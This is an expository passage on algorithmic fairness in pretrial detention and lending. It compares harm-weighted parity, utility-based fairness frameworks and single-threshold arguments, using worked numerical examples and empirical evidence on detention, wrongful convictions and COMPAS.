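More than half of the people in jail awaiting trial have children under 18. Huq (2019) argues in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* that minority children bear an unconscionable burden from separation, and points to the disproportionate number of them in foster care. This is again evidence that the harm is more frequent among minorities. To show that it is also more severe, researchers would have to find that losing a parent to jail harms a Black child more than a white child.

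Dobbie and Yang looked for such wider effects by comparing counties. For poverty and employment, they asked whether counties where detention rose between 2000 and 2009 did worse than others. For children, they compared detention rates in 1990 with the later incomes of local children from poor families. The table shows the change associated with a 10-percentage-point higher detention rate, after adjusting for other county characteristics, with standard errors in parentheses.

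| | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate (percentage points) | +3.3 (1.5) | +0.6 (0.8) |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −4.1 (1.2) | −1.3 (0.5) |
| Children's later income rank (percentiles) | −0.6 (0.2) | −1.1 (0.4) |

The first two rows fit the claim that detention hurts Black communities more, and the third suggests the opposite. In a 2022 research summary for the Cato Institute, Dobbie and Yang describe the results for children as having "no systematic pattern by race".

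There are good reasons to distrust all three rows. The poverty and employment figures come from only 24 counties, and the adjusted versions control for 11 county characteristics, which leaves little information to estimate anything else. Dobbie and Yang stress that the counties did not change their detention rates at random. The results for children are also sensitive to the adjustment. Across all races, a detention rate 10 points higher went with a rise of 0.2 percentiles before adjustment and a fall of 0.7 after it.

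Even a reliable version of the table would mix how often people are detained with how much harm each detention does. A county's detention rate covers only defendants, so where police arrest a larger share of Black residents, the same rise in the rate jails a larger share of them. Black poverty could then rise faster even if each detention did the same damage to the people it affected.

The philosopher's version of the claim avoids this problem by making the harm of each detention depend on how common detention already is. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that majority-Black neighborhoods already have so many people behind bars that further detentions harm the whole community by breaking up networks that residents rely on. In a neighborhood where few people go to jail, relatives and friends can absorb the loss of one person. On this account, a false positive rate of 20% in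 both groups would harm Black communities more.

Zhang's argument depends on each additional detention in a neighborhood doing more harm than the one before. If every detention did the same harm, a heavily policed area would suffer more only because it has more detentions. Increasing harm is plausible for childcare or rent, where a family may manage without one earner but not without two. It is less obvious for stigma, which could weaken in places where many people have been to jail. Zhang infers the increase from high incarceration rates and research on their effects, and does not estimate how the harm of one more detention changes with the number of people already in jail. Such an estimate would support the argument better than another count of how many people each neighborhood loses.

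### Who is wrongly convicted

A wrongful conviction is a mistake about what a person did, while a wrongful detention is a mistake about what a person would have done if released. Detention can lead to wrongful convictions because it encourages guilty pleas. Heaton and colleagues worry particularly about misdemeanors, where an innocent defendant may plead guilty to get out of jail.

The National Registry of Exonerations collects cases in which American authorities have cleared someone after a conviction. Its 2022 report, *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States*, covers about 3,200 exonerations since 1989. Black people made up 53% of those exonerated but less than 14% of the population. The Registry calculated that an innocent Black person was about seven times as likely as an innocent white person to be convicted of a serious crime, and 19 times as likely to be convicted of a drug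 crime.

These ratios describe frequency, and part of the gap arises because police and courts deal with more Black suspects. Comparing only convicted people removes some of that effect. The Registry estimated that Black people convicted of murder were about 80% more likely to be innocent than others convicted of murder. Exonerations include only discovered errors, so this estimate could be too high or too low if lawyers find it easier to reopen some groups' cases.

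The Registry also has some evidence on severity. According to its 2017 report on race, Black people exonerated of murder had spent about three years longer in prison than white people exonerated of murder, and for sexual assault the gap was more than four years. These are large differences in the harm of a single error, but they concern the most serious crimes, where prison terms run to decades, and do not apply to a week in a county jail.

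Cases closer to pretrial detention come from Harris County, where the Registry recorded more than 130 people who had pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory tests found no illegal drugs. About 62% of them were Black, compared with about 20% of the county's population. These errors were discovered because the laboratory kept testing after the pleas. When an innocent person pleads guilty to trespassing, there is no sample to test, so most errors of that kind are probably never recorded.

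### Who is hurt by a wrongful release

When a court releases someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, the main harm falls on the victim. Comparing this harm across groups therefore requires knowing who the victims are. Researchers have seldom linked released defendants to the people they injured, so most of the evidence comes from general crime statistics.

Most homicide victims are killed by someone of their own race. In the FBI's figures for 2019, which cover killings with one victim and one known offender, the offender was Black in about 89% of killings of Black victims and white in 79% of killings of white victims. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics reported that Black people were killed at more than six times the rate of white people in 2023. If released defendants resemble other offenders, Black communities bear a disproportionate share of the worst consequences of wrongful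 release, as well as of wrongful detention.

Less serious violence is spread more evenly across races. In 2019, the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of households about crimes they have experienced, recorded about 19 violent victimizations per 1,000 Black residents and 21 per 1,000 white residents. Income made a bigger difference than race in the survey for 2008 to 2012, when people in poor households suffered violence at more than twice the rate of people in high-income households. A court worried about murder would therefore see a different mix of victims than a court worried about assault.

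Zhang accepts that false negatives harm Black communities but doubts that the extra harm is disproportionate, because the example assumes equal false negative rates for both groups. But Zhang rejects the inference from equal error rates to proportionate harm for false positives, and it fails for false negatives for the same reason. A neighborhood with many shootings may find it as hard to cope with another shooting as a neighborhood with many jailed parents finds it to cope with another arrest.

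Groups can also differ in how often marginal releases lead to rearrest. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) estimated that white defendants at the margin of release were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended than Black defendants at the margin. Judges had apparently been detaining Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants. Releasing one more marginal Black defendant would then lead to fewer new arrests than releasing one more marginal white defendant. The evidence is weaker for violent crime, which matters most. In a related comparison, between defendants who had to post cash bail and those who did not, the racial gap in rearrests for such crimes was only 2.2 points, with a standard error of 4.0.

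Heaton and colleagues found that detention made misdemeanor defendants in Harris County more likely to offend later. If that is right, wrongful detention also harms some people who live near the defendant and have never been to court. Counting them would raise the estimated harm from false positives in the same neighborhoods where false negatives do serious harm. How a court should weigh the two errors depends on the ratio of their harms, which stays the same if both double.

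### How far the evidence goes

The effect of detention on convictions is well established, at least for marginal defendants in a few large cities. It is also well established that American courts detain Black defendants and wrongly convict Black people more often. A single wrongful detention may also do more harm to a Black defendant. This is a reasonable inference from the New York hiring experiment, longer jail stays and research on neighborhoods with high incarceration, but the few direct comparisons of detention's effects by race do not consistently support it.

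Nobody has measured the total harm of a false positive, including the harm to family and neighbors, separately for each group. Nobody has done the same for false negatives by tracing released defendants' victims and recording who they were and how badly they suffered.

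## How can harm be written into a fairness constraint?

In its simplest form, harm-weighted parity is a single equation:

h(A) × FPR(A) = h(B) × FPR(B)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, and h(A) is the damage that one wrongful detention does to a member of group A. The weights below are invented, but some of the problems they illustrate would remain even with perfect measurements.

### The two groups with weights

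In the earlier example, the court wrongly detains 20% of the people in each group who would not reoffend. Suppose a wrongful detention does 3 units of harm to a member of group A and 2 units to a member of group B. The average harm per person who would not reoffend is then 0.6 units in group A and 0.4 units in group B. If the court changes the rates to 16% for group A and 24% for group B, the average is 0.48 units in both.

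| | Equal rates | Harm-weighted parity |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 20% and 20% | 16% and 24% |
| Wrongful detentions, A and B | 120 and 160 | 96 and 192 |
| Total wrongful detentions | 280 | 288 |
| Units of harm, A and B | 360 and 320 | 288 and 384 |
| Total harm | 680 | 672 |

The court now wrongly detains eight more people but does slightly less harm in total. It wrongly detains 24 fewer people in group A, which removes 72 units of harm, and 32 more in group B, which adds 64. The net reduction depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B had 1,000 people who would not reoffend, the same change in rates would add 80 units there and total harm would rise. Harm-weighted parity aims to divide harm evenly, so it does not always reduce the total.

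The rule also fixes only the ratio between the two rates. Any pair in the ratio of 2 to 3 satisfies it, such as 8% and 12% or 40% and 60%, and so does releasing everybody. The court therefore needs a second aim, such as making as few mistakes as possible, to settle how high the rates should be. If the court spares people in group A by raising the threshold for detaining them, it will usually also release more people in that group who go on to reoffend, and the equation doesn't include the harm to their victims.

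Pleiss and colleagues had already used a broader version that covers both errors. They give each group a cost of a × FPR + b × FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate and a and b can differ between groups. They require the two groups' costs to be equal. They also want the risk scores to stay calibrated, which limits what a court can do. For a score, they replace the false positive rate with the average score among people without the trait. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone in a group the group's base rate. In group B that is 20%, so if a is 2 and b is 0, group B's cost cannot exceed 0.4.

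Suppose the best available score gives people who would not reoffend an average risk of 10% in group A and 8% in group B. With weights of 3 and 2, the costs are 0.30 and 0.16. If nobody can improve the score for group A, the method equalizes the costs by replacing 58% of group B's scores, chosen at random, with the base rate of 20%. If group A's average were above about 13%, even replacing every score in group B would not equalize them. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this much randomness.

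### Whom to average over

The calculation so far divides each group's harm by the number of people who would not reoffend. If we divide by all 1,000 defendants in each group instead, the average harm with equal rates is 0.36 units in group A and 0.32 in group B. With rates of 16% and 24%, it is 0.288 and 0.384. The change in rates that equalized harm among people who would not reoffend therefore raises group B's average harm per defendant above group A's.

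Dividing the harm by the number of people detained gives a third answer. In the original table, the court detained 420 people in group A and 310 in group B, so at equal rates the harm per detainee was 0.86 in group A and 1.03 in group B. The same decisions therefore burden group A more if we average over defendants and group B more if we average over detainees.

The usual argument for averaging only over people who would not reoffend is that they have the strongest claim to go free. But a defendant who has just been charged may care more about the average over all defendants, because it covers everyone in the same position, whatever they would later do. To equalize that average at 0.34, the court would need false positive rates of about 19% and 21%, which are much closer together than 16% and 24%.

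*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) defines a cost that is 1 for each false positive and 0 otherwise, averages it over a whole group, and mistakenly equates the result with the false positive rate, which is an average over only the group's actual negatives. In the example with equal rates, the whole-group average is 12% in group A and 16% in group B, although both false positive rates are 20%.

### Ramnarayan's rule for loans

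Ramnarayan worked out a detailed rule of this kind for lending and called it equalized financial impact. Lending is a convenient case because economists have studied how much an extra dollar is worth to people with different incomes. The harmful error here is a false negative, which means refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

Ramnarayan attaches the weight to the applicant's income instead of the applicant's group. Let ψ(b) be the value of a loan of fixed size to a creditworthy person with income b. The rule is

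Σ P(Ŷ = 0, income = b | Y = 1, G = A) × ψ(b) = Σ P(Ŷ = 0, income = b | Y = 1, G = B) × ψ(b)

where each sum runs over all incomes b. The probability on the left is the chance that a creditworthy member of group A has income b and the bank refuses the loan. Multiplying by ψ(b) and adding up gives the average value that creditworthy members of group A lose through wrongful refusals. The right-hand side does the same for group B.

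Ramnarayan's example has one group with a median income of $25,000 and another with a median of $120,000. He also cites a common model in which well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. He does not apply the model to these incomes, but if everyone in each group earned the median, it would imply that a wrongful refusal does 120,000/25,000, or 4.8, times as much harm in the poorer group.

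That ratio requires a large gap between the two groups' error rates. A bank that wrongly refuses 24% of creditworthy applicants in the richer group could wrongly refuse only 5% of those in the poorer group. If it could not reduce the poorer group's rate below 10%, it would have to refuse at least 48% of creditworthy applicants in the richer group. If the poorer group's rate were above 21%, the bank could not equalize the harm even by refusing every applicant in the richer group.

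The figure of 4.8 is also less reliable than it looks. It compares the value of one extra dollar, but a loan is many dollars. Under the same model, receiving $10,000 is worth about 4.2 times as much to the poorer person. The figure also ignores differences in income within each group. If a third of the poorer group earned $12,500, a third $25,000 and a third $50,000, its median would not change, but its average weight would be 5.6 times that of the richer group. This is a good reason to weight each income separately, as Ramnarayan does.

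The method assumes that the value of the loan depends only on income, is never negative, falls smoothly as income rises, and has an upper limit. The upper limit rules out using one over income as the weight without a cap, because the weight would grow without bound as income approached zero. The bank might then have to approve every creditworthy applicant with no income, because each would count for so much.

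Incomes can take any value, so no bank has enough data to estimate a refusal rate for each one. Ramnarayan therefore sorts incomes into bands. He scales ψ so that its highest value is 1, then draws the bands so that ψ varies by no more than a small amount ε within each. This takes about 1/ε bands. If the bank sets ψ to one over income, treating incomes below $10,000 as $10,000, and sets ε at 0.1, it needs ten bands. The lowest covers incomes up to about $11,100, the ninth runs from $50,000 to $100,000, and the last covers everyone above that. The bands are narrower at low incomes because ψ changes fastest there.

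Giving everyone in a band the same weight introduces an error of at most ε per applicant, and so at most ε in each group's average. If the banded averages are equal, the true ones can differ by at most 2ε. In the example, that is 0.2, which is large on a scale where refusing the poorest applicant counts as a harm of 1. In practice, the error is much smaller, because only wrongly refused applicants contribute to it. If the bank refuses no more than 20% of the creditworthy people in either group, each group's average is off by at most 0.02, and the true averages differ by at most 0.04.

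The last step adjusts an existing classifier without retraining it, using the method of Hardt and colleagues. For each combination of group and income band, the bank chooses two probabilities:

- the chance of approving a person whom the classifier approved
- the chance of approving a person whom the classifier refused

With two groups and ten bands, that makes 40 numbers. The expected cost of the bank's mistakes is a weighted sum of these numbers, and so is each side of the fairness equation. The problem is therefore a linear program, a standard type that computers solve quickly. The solution is the set of probabilities with the lowest expected cost among all those that give the two groups equal harm. (The paper prints the fairness equation in the program with the symbol for the original classifier, which must be a slip, since it would leave nothing to adjust.)

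The bank needs enough past applicants in every combination to estimate these rates, so more detailed weights quickly become impractical. Ten levels each of income, savings and family size would give 1,000 combinations per group.

Another limitation is that the rule compares groups and does not protect poor applicants as such. Suppose two groups have the same mix of rich and poor applicants. If a bank wrongly refuses, in each group, 20% of the poor and none of the rich, it satisfies the equation although the poor bear all the harm.

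Ramnarayan ran no experiments. When ψ is the same for everyone, the program reduces to the original method and keeps its guarantee on accuracy. For all other cases, he left the analysis of accuracy to future work and warned that accuracy could suffer badly. He also did not know what shape the weights should take for the opposite mistake, lending to people who cannot repay. That mistake may be worse for the poor, whom it can trap in debt.

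### A table of benefits and harms

A single weight covers one kind of error, but correct decisions affect people too. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, start from a table with a number for each combination of decision and truth. For detention, the table is

| | Would not reoffend | Would reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Released | u00 | u01 |
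| Detained | u10 | u11 |

Each entry in the table is the defendant's utility. The harm weight for a wrongful detention is u00 − u10, the utility of being correctly released minus the utility of being wrongly detained. Baumann and colleagues mostly use one table for everyone, but they note that each group could have its own. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the same resources do not give everyone the same ability to live as they choose.

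Their medical example shows why all four entries can matter. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over one year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a patient treated without side effects loses nothing, and a patient with side effects loses 0.8. A patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects should expect to lose 0.48 years with the drug and 0.4 without it. If the hospital treats more patients like this to give two groups the same treatment rate, it makes those patients worse off on average.

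Someone using this approach also has to choose which groups to compare, which members of each group to average over, and what counts as a fair distribution. Baumann and colleagues call the choice of members a "claim differentiator", since it separates people with different moral claims to a good outcome. In the detention example, the average could cover all defendants, only those who would not reoffend, or only those whom the court detains.

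The fair distribution need not be an equal one. Suppose a court can choose among three pairs of false positive rates, with harm weights of 3 and 2 as before:

| Rates in A and B | Harm per person who would not reoffend, A and B | Equal? | Harm to the worse-off group | Sum, counting the worse-off group twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.60 and 0.40 | No | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 16% and 24% | 0.48 and 0.48 | Yes | 0.48 | 1.44 |
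| 16% and 20% | 0.48 and 0.40 | No | 0.48 | 1.36 |

An egalitarian picks rates of 16% for group A and 24% for group B, even though 16% and 20% is better for group B and no worse for group A. The maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worse-off group as well off as possible, and it ranks the two options equally. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse-off group without ignoring the other, so it ranks 16% and 20% higher. Sufficientarianism only requires every group to reach some minimum, and both options pass if that minimum allows an average harm of 0.5. Harm-weighted parity is the egalitarian version, and someone can accept unequal harm weights without accepting that the products of rate and weight should be equal.

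### Why equal opportunity assumes equal harm

Baumann and colleagues use this framework to prove that the standard fairness tests are special cases in which utility does not depend on group. The proof for equal opportunity takes only a few lines. In lending, let u11 be the utility of a creditworthy person who gets a loan, and u01 the utility of one who does not. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of creditworthy people who get loans. The average utility of creditworthy people in group A is

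U(A) = u01 × (1 − TPR(A)) + u11 × TPR(A) = u01 + (u11 − u01) × TPR(A)

If u01 and u11 are the same in group B, then

U(B) = u01 + (u11 − u01) × TPR(B)

If we set U(A) equal to U(B) and subtract u01 from both sides, we get (u11 − u01) × TPR(A) = (u11 − u01) × TPR(B). As long as getting the loan changes utility, u11 − u01 is not zero, and dividing by it gives TPR(A) = TPR(B), which is equal opportunity. The steps also work in reverse, so equal utility and equal true positive rates are equivalent conditions.

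The same argument gives the other tests when we average over different people. Averaging over people without the trait gives equal false positive rates, and averaging separately over people with and without the trait gives equalized odds. Averaging over people who received a positive decision gives predictive parity. Each result holds only if the relevant table entries are the same in both groups.

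Once the entries differ, a complication appears that the standard tests hide. With a single table, equalizing the benefit of correct approvals is the same as equalizing the harm of wrongful refusals, because the true positive rate and the false negative rate add up to 100%. With separate tables, these aims can point in opposite directions. Suppose again that a loan is worth 4.8 units to a poor applicant and 1 unit to a rich one:

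| | Poor group approved | Rich group approved | Units per creditworthy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm from refusals | 95% | 76% | 0.24 lost in each |
| Equal benefit from approvals | 20% | 96% | 0.96 gained in each |

A lender that equalizes the harm of refusals across rich and poor applicants has to approve more poor applicants than rich ones. If it equalizes the benefit of approvals instead, it has to approve far fewer poor applicants than rich ones, because each loan helps a poor person so much that a few are enough to match the rich group's total benefit. The two constraints differ only in their baseline, since harm is measured relative to having the loan and benefit relative to not having it.

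Baumann and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every entry changes nothing, so users can choose a convenient zero. This holds when both groups share a table or add the same constant, but not when each group has its own zero. Harm-weighted parity avoids the perverse result by measuring each error as a loss compared with the correct decision, but an evaluator who fills in a full table for each group and equalizes the averages could easily produce that result by accident.

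### Good outcomes instead of average outcomes

In *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, Blandin and Kash (2021) compare each group's chance of a good outcome instead of its average utility. They choose a minimum acceptable level of welfare, τ, and require the probability that a person's welfare W reaches that level, P(W ≥ τ), to be the same in both groups. Their version of equal opportunity applies this requirement only to qualified people. The usual fairness definitions follow if W is the decision itself and τ is set so that a positive decision counts as good.

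A threshold makes the rule easier to explain, but it discards information about how severe the bad outcomes are. In the detention example, if every wrongful detention falls below the minimum, false positive rates of 20% in both groups satisfy the rule, even though detention does 3 units of harm in group A and 2 in group B. If only a loss of 3 units falls below the minimum, nobody in group B can have a bad outcome, so the court may not wrongly detain anyone in group A.

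Blandin and Kash make a more useful change by counting as qualified everyone who would not reoffend if released, whatever the court actually did. Past outcomes can differ from this, because a defendant may have stayed out of trouble only because the court detained them, or reoffended only because of their time in jail. An invented example shows how much the definition can matter. Each group has 100 people who would not reoffend whether released or detained, and 60 who would reoffend only if released.

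| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, released | 80 | 60 |
| Safe, detained | 20 | 40 |
| Would reoffend only if released, released | 0 | 40 |
| Would reoffend only if released, detained | 60 | 20 |
| People seen not to reoffend | 160 | 120 |
| Share of them detained | 50% | 50% |
| Share of safe people detained | 20% | 40% |

An auditor who looks only at who reoffended would find the same rate of detention in both groups, even though the court wrongly detains safe minority defendants twice as often. Multiplying the observed rates by accurate harm weights would not correct this error. The true rates are harder to measure because nobody sees what a detained person would have done if released.

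Blandin and Kash also compared decision trees with support vector machines on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan records. The support vector machines were more accurate and looked fairer to men and women on the usual measures. But the decision trees led to fewer defaults and spread them more evenly, so they did better on both cost and fairness when a default cost five times as much as a wrongful refusal. The experiment shows that the choice of utility can reverse a ranking of classifiers. However, its minimum level of welfare was low enough for a wrongful refusal to count as acceptable, so its fairness measure leaves out the harm that Ramnarayan cared about most. The experiment also uses the same costs for men and women.

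In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) give each group its own table. They treat lending as involving a lender, the applicants, and a social planner who judges how utility is distributed among the applicants. They calculate the available combinations of profit and fairness and leave the parties to choose one, instead of imposing a constraint at the start.

In the German Credit example, with separate thresholds for each group, a planner who wanted no gap in utility between the groups would reduce the lender's utility by more than a quarter from its maximum. A planner who wanted to make the worse-off group as well off as possible (maximin) could leave the lender with about 98% of that maximum.

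The main tests by Gupta and colleagues use the same table for every group. In one extra test, they assigned women a higher benefit than men from a repaid loan. The general pattern was the same, and some randomness in decisions still widened the range of available trade-offs. They chose the benefit themselves, so the test shows how the method behaves, not whether loans help women more. Their formula averages utility over everyone in a group, including people who would default. If nothing else changed, a higher benefit for women would lead an egalitarian planner to approve fewer of them, for the reason shown in the table of approval rates.

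### Weights that ignore who is harmed

Many methods weight errors by type but use the same weights for every group. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, begin with a total loss that gives each false negative a weight of α and each false positive a weight of β for every group. The formula also multiplies each group's errors by the group's share of the population, which accounts for its size but not for how much an error hurts its members.

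Wu and colleagues then limit unfairness by allowing the groups' false negative rates to differ by at most a tolerance, τ, such as 5 percentage points. (Blandin and Kash use τ for a different quantity, the minimum level of welfare.) This makes a solution easier to find than requiring equal rates would, and it can improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues do not test the proposal on data.

Under the usual labels, the printed expression for the false negative rate describes a false positive rate. The final version of the formula also drops the term for false positives, which leaves only false negatives to minimize. A court could then get a perfect score by detaining everyone, because the false negative rate would be zero in every group. Restoring the missing term would fix this.

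Wu and colleagues themselves raise the more basic objection that a tolerance of 5 points may let a bank continue to refuse creditworthy Black applicants more often than white ones. Using the tolerance instead to give Black applicants a lower rate of wrongful refusals than white applicants would invite a legal challenge as affirmative action.

Harm weights give a reason to choose a direction, but a tolerance on the raw rates can get in their way. The rates of 16% and 24% that equalized harm in the two-group example are 8 points apart, so a 5-point tolerance on false positive rates would forbid them. A court that wanted both ideas could put the tolerance on harm instead:

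|h(A) × FPR(A) − h(B) × FPR(B)| ≤ τ

With a tolerance of 0.1 units, rates of 18% and 22% would be enough.

A formula can also give each group a different weight without those weights representing harm. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a classifier to identify patients whose disease would progress to kidney failure. They wanted it to miss no larger a share of the Black, Hispanic and Asian patients who needed attention than of those in a reference group, so they penalized each group's shortfall in true positive rate, with a separate weight for each group.

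A constraint sets the most unfairness the user will accept, while a penalty sets how much accuracy the user will give up to reduce it. Nakamoto and colleagues tried many random combinations of penalty weights and kept the one with the best overall score for accuracy and fairness. A large weight for Asian patients, for example, might mean only that the gap for that group was hard to close. It would not mean that a missed diagnosis hurt them more.

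### Differences and ratios

If the two groups' harms are exactly equal, it doesn't matter whether we compare them by subtracting or dividing. But courts and banks will rarely achieve exact equality, and the two comparisons treat a remaining gap differently. Than prefers ratios. Average harms of 0.51 and 0.50 differ by 0.01, and so do harms of 0.02 and 0.01, but in the second case one group suffers twice as much as the other.

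Ratios have an advantage for harm weights because harm has no natural unit. At equal false positive rates, the two groups in the example bear 0.6 and 0.4 units of harm. If the weights were written as 30 and 20, the difference would be 2 instead of 0.2, and a tolerance of 0.1 would be ten times stricter, but the ratio would still be 1.5. A court that uses ratios only has to know how much worse detention is for one group than for the other.

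A ratio requires a meaningful zero, because adding the same constant to both groups' utilities changes their ratio but not their difference. Ratios can also exaggerate tiny risks. A group with an average harm of 0.0002 bears twice as much as one with 0.0001, but hardly anyone would redesign a court system over that difference. Than addresses this by setting a floor and dividing by it whenever the denominator would otherwise be smaller.

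Than also proves a limit that applies to any nonnegative cost, including harm. If even the most efficient rule leaves one group with an average cost of 0.3, no rule that gives both groups the same cost can bring the overall average below 0.3. The limit rules nothing out if wrongful detention is the only cost, because a court could reduce that cost to zero by releasing everyone. It matters once wrongful releases also count as a cost.

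### The weights that would make COMPAS equal

In ProPublica's data, COMPAS had false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. For these rates to produce equal harm, a wrongful higher-risk label would have to hurt a white defendant about 1.9 times as much as a Black one. The evidence on unequal harm is too weak and mixed to support a ratio like that.

If the weights were instead 3 for Black defendants and 2 for white defendants, the average harm would be 1.35 and 0.47 units, a ratio of almost 3 to 1. To equalize the harm without changing the rate for white defendants, the rate for Black defendants would have to fall to about 16%. That would mean about 280 wrongly labeled Black defendants in the data instead of 805.

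The comparison also depends on which defendants the harm is averaged over. In the original data, 49% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants were not arrested again. Wrongful labels therefore affected about 22% of all Black defendants and 14% of all white defendants. Averaged over all defendants in each group, the harm would be equal if a wrongful label hurt a white defendant about one and a half times as much as a Black defendant.

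These weights represent the harm of a wrongful label rather than the harm of detention itself. The harm of a wrongful label depends partly on how often judges detain people who have one. If judges followed high scores more often for Black defendants, a wrongful label would do them more harm on average, even if detention hurt everyone equally.

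## Should some groups face a different risk threshold for detention?

Long's alternative to harm-weighted parity was to base the decision threshold on harm and accept whatever error rates follow. A court using this approach would try to minimize the total harm from its mistakes, and it could calculate the threshold from the harm each kind of mistake does.

### From two costs to one threshold

Let r be the probability that a defendant would reoffend if released. Let c(FP) be the cost of detaining someone who would not reoffend, and c(FN) the cost of releasing someone who would. If the court detains the defendant, the chance that it has made a mistake is 1 − r, so the expected cost is (1 − r) × c(FP). If it releases the defendant, the expected cost is r × c(FN). Detention is the less costly choice when

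(1 − r) × c(FP) < r × c(FN)

Adding r × c(FP) to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule. The court should detain when

r > c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN))

Suppose a wrongful detention does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful release does 4. The risk threshold for detention is then 1/5, or 20%. If the harm from wrongful detention doubles, the threshold rises to 2/6, or 33%. If both harms double, it is 2/10, which is 20% again. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so a group that suffers twice as much from both kinds of mistake should face the same threshold as everyone else.

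Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a longer formula that also includes the benefits of correct decisions, and it reduces to this one when those benefits are zero. They simplify it differently for detention, where detaining anyone does harm, whether or not the person would have reoffended, and the benefit is the crime prevented. The threshold becomes the harm of a detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the harm, the court should detain people with at least a 50% risk.

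In the second version, if a detention does 1 unit of harm and preventing a crime does 5 units of good, the threshold is 20%, as in the first version. Doubling the harm of detention raises it to 40%, compared with 33% in the first version, because the extra harm also counts for people who would have reoffended. The second version suits spillover harm better, since a child loses a parent to jail whether or not the parent would have reoffended.

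### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies, Goel and several co-authors have argued that a court should normally apply the same risk threshold to everyone. The formal result is in Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They define the "immediate utility" of a detention rule as the average of

d(x) × (r(x) − c)

over all defendants, where d(x) is again 1 for detention and 0 for release, r(x) is the person's risk, and c is the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. Each detained person whose risk is above c adds to the total, and each one below c reduces it. The best rule is therefore to detain everyone above c and nobody below it, whatever group they belong to.

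The authors also proved that a court that insists on equal false positive rates should still detain the riskiest people in each group, but with a separate threshold for each. The proof relies on swapping defendants. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10% risk while releasing others with a 50% risk. Nine of the ten would not reoffend. If the court instead frees all ten and detains 18 people with a 50% risk, nine of those 18 would not reoffend either, so the number of wrongful detentions stays the same, but the court prevents nine crimes instead of one.

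An invented example shows the harm that equal rates can do. Groups C and D each have 1,000 defendants, and the court estimates their risk accurately.

| Risk of reoffending | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 700 |
| 30% | 400 | 200 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |

Suppose that in both groups, detaining someone who would not reoffend costs 1 unit and releasing someone who would reoffend costs 4. The court then detains everyone with a 30% or 50% risk of reoffending. The false positive rate is 51% in group C (380 of the 740 who would not reoffend) and 23% in group D (190 of 820). The total cost of errors is 1,010 units.

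The court could satisfy the fairness test by equalizing the rates at either 23% or 51%. To reach 23%, it would release about 300 of the medium-risk people in group C, which would raise the total harm to about 1,160. To reach 51%, it would detain about 260 more people in group D who are low-risk and probably harmless, for a slightly lower total of about 1,140.

The rates differ because group C has more people with medium and high risks. A threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, whose risk is close to 20%, while an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the margin. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In a 2023 rewrite with three more authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel proved that for almost every possible set of risk distributions, no rule that maximizes utility gives equal false positive rates. The rates could be equal only by coincidence,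 and a tiny change in either group could make them differ again.

Corbett-Davies and Goel had already tested the argument on COMPAS data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. They supposed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. Equalizing false positive rates with the least loss of benefit then required a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but later describes the white threshold as too strict.) White defendants with a 20% risk would go to jail even though the expected benefit did not justify it. Black defendants with a 28% risk would go free, and if they committed violent crimes, most victims would be from their own communities.

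The claim that 31% is too lenient holds only if detention does the same harm to everyone. Since the threshold is the harm of a detention divided by the value of preventing a crime, 31% would be the right threshold for Black defendants if detaining one of them did about a quarter more harm than detaining a white defendant. This difference is much smaller than the doubling in the earlier example, but the existing evidence is too weak to confirm even this.

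The Broward data also count against the idea that equalizing error rates encourages better predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which would be 50% if scores were assigned at random. It was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so worse predictions did not explain the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The researchers then deliberately made Black defendants' scores less accurate by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people. This reduced the false positive rate, which matched the white rate once accuracy had fallen to 57%. A court that equalized the rates this way would choose which Black defendants to detain largely by chance instead of by risk.

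### Patients and defendants

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, make the same argument about diabetes screening. Patients benefit from a test if their risk is above about 1.5%. With that threshold, doctors would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. But some white patients would then be tested without benefiting, and some Asian patients would miss a test that would benefit them.

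The comparison with detention is imperfect because a patient bears both the burden of the test and the harm of a missed disease, whereas a defendant bears much of the harm of detention and possible victims get the benefit. Setting the threshold too high for a group therefore harms Asian patients but benefits the Black defendants it frees. It harms Black people as a group only if they suffer enough of the resulting crime.

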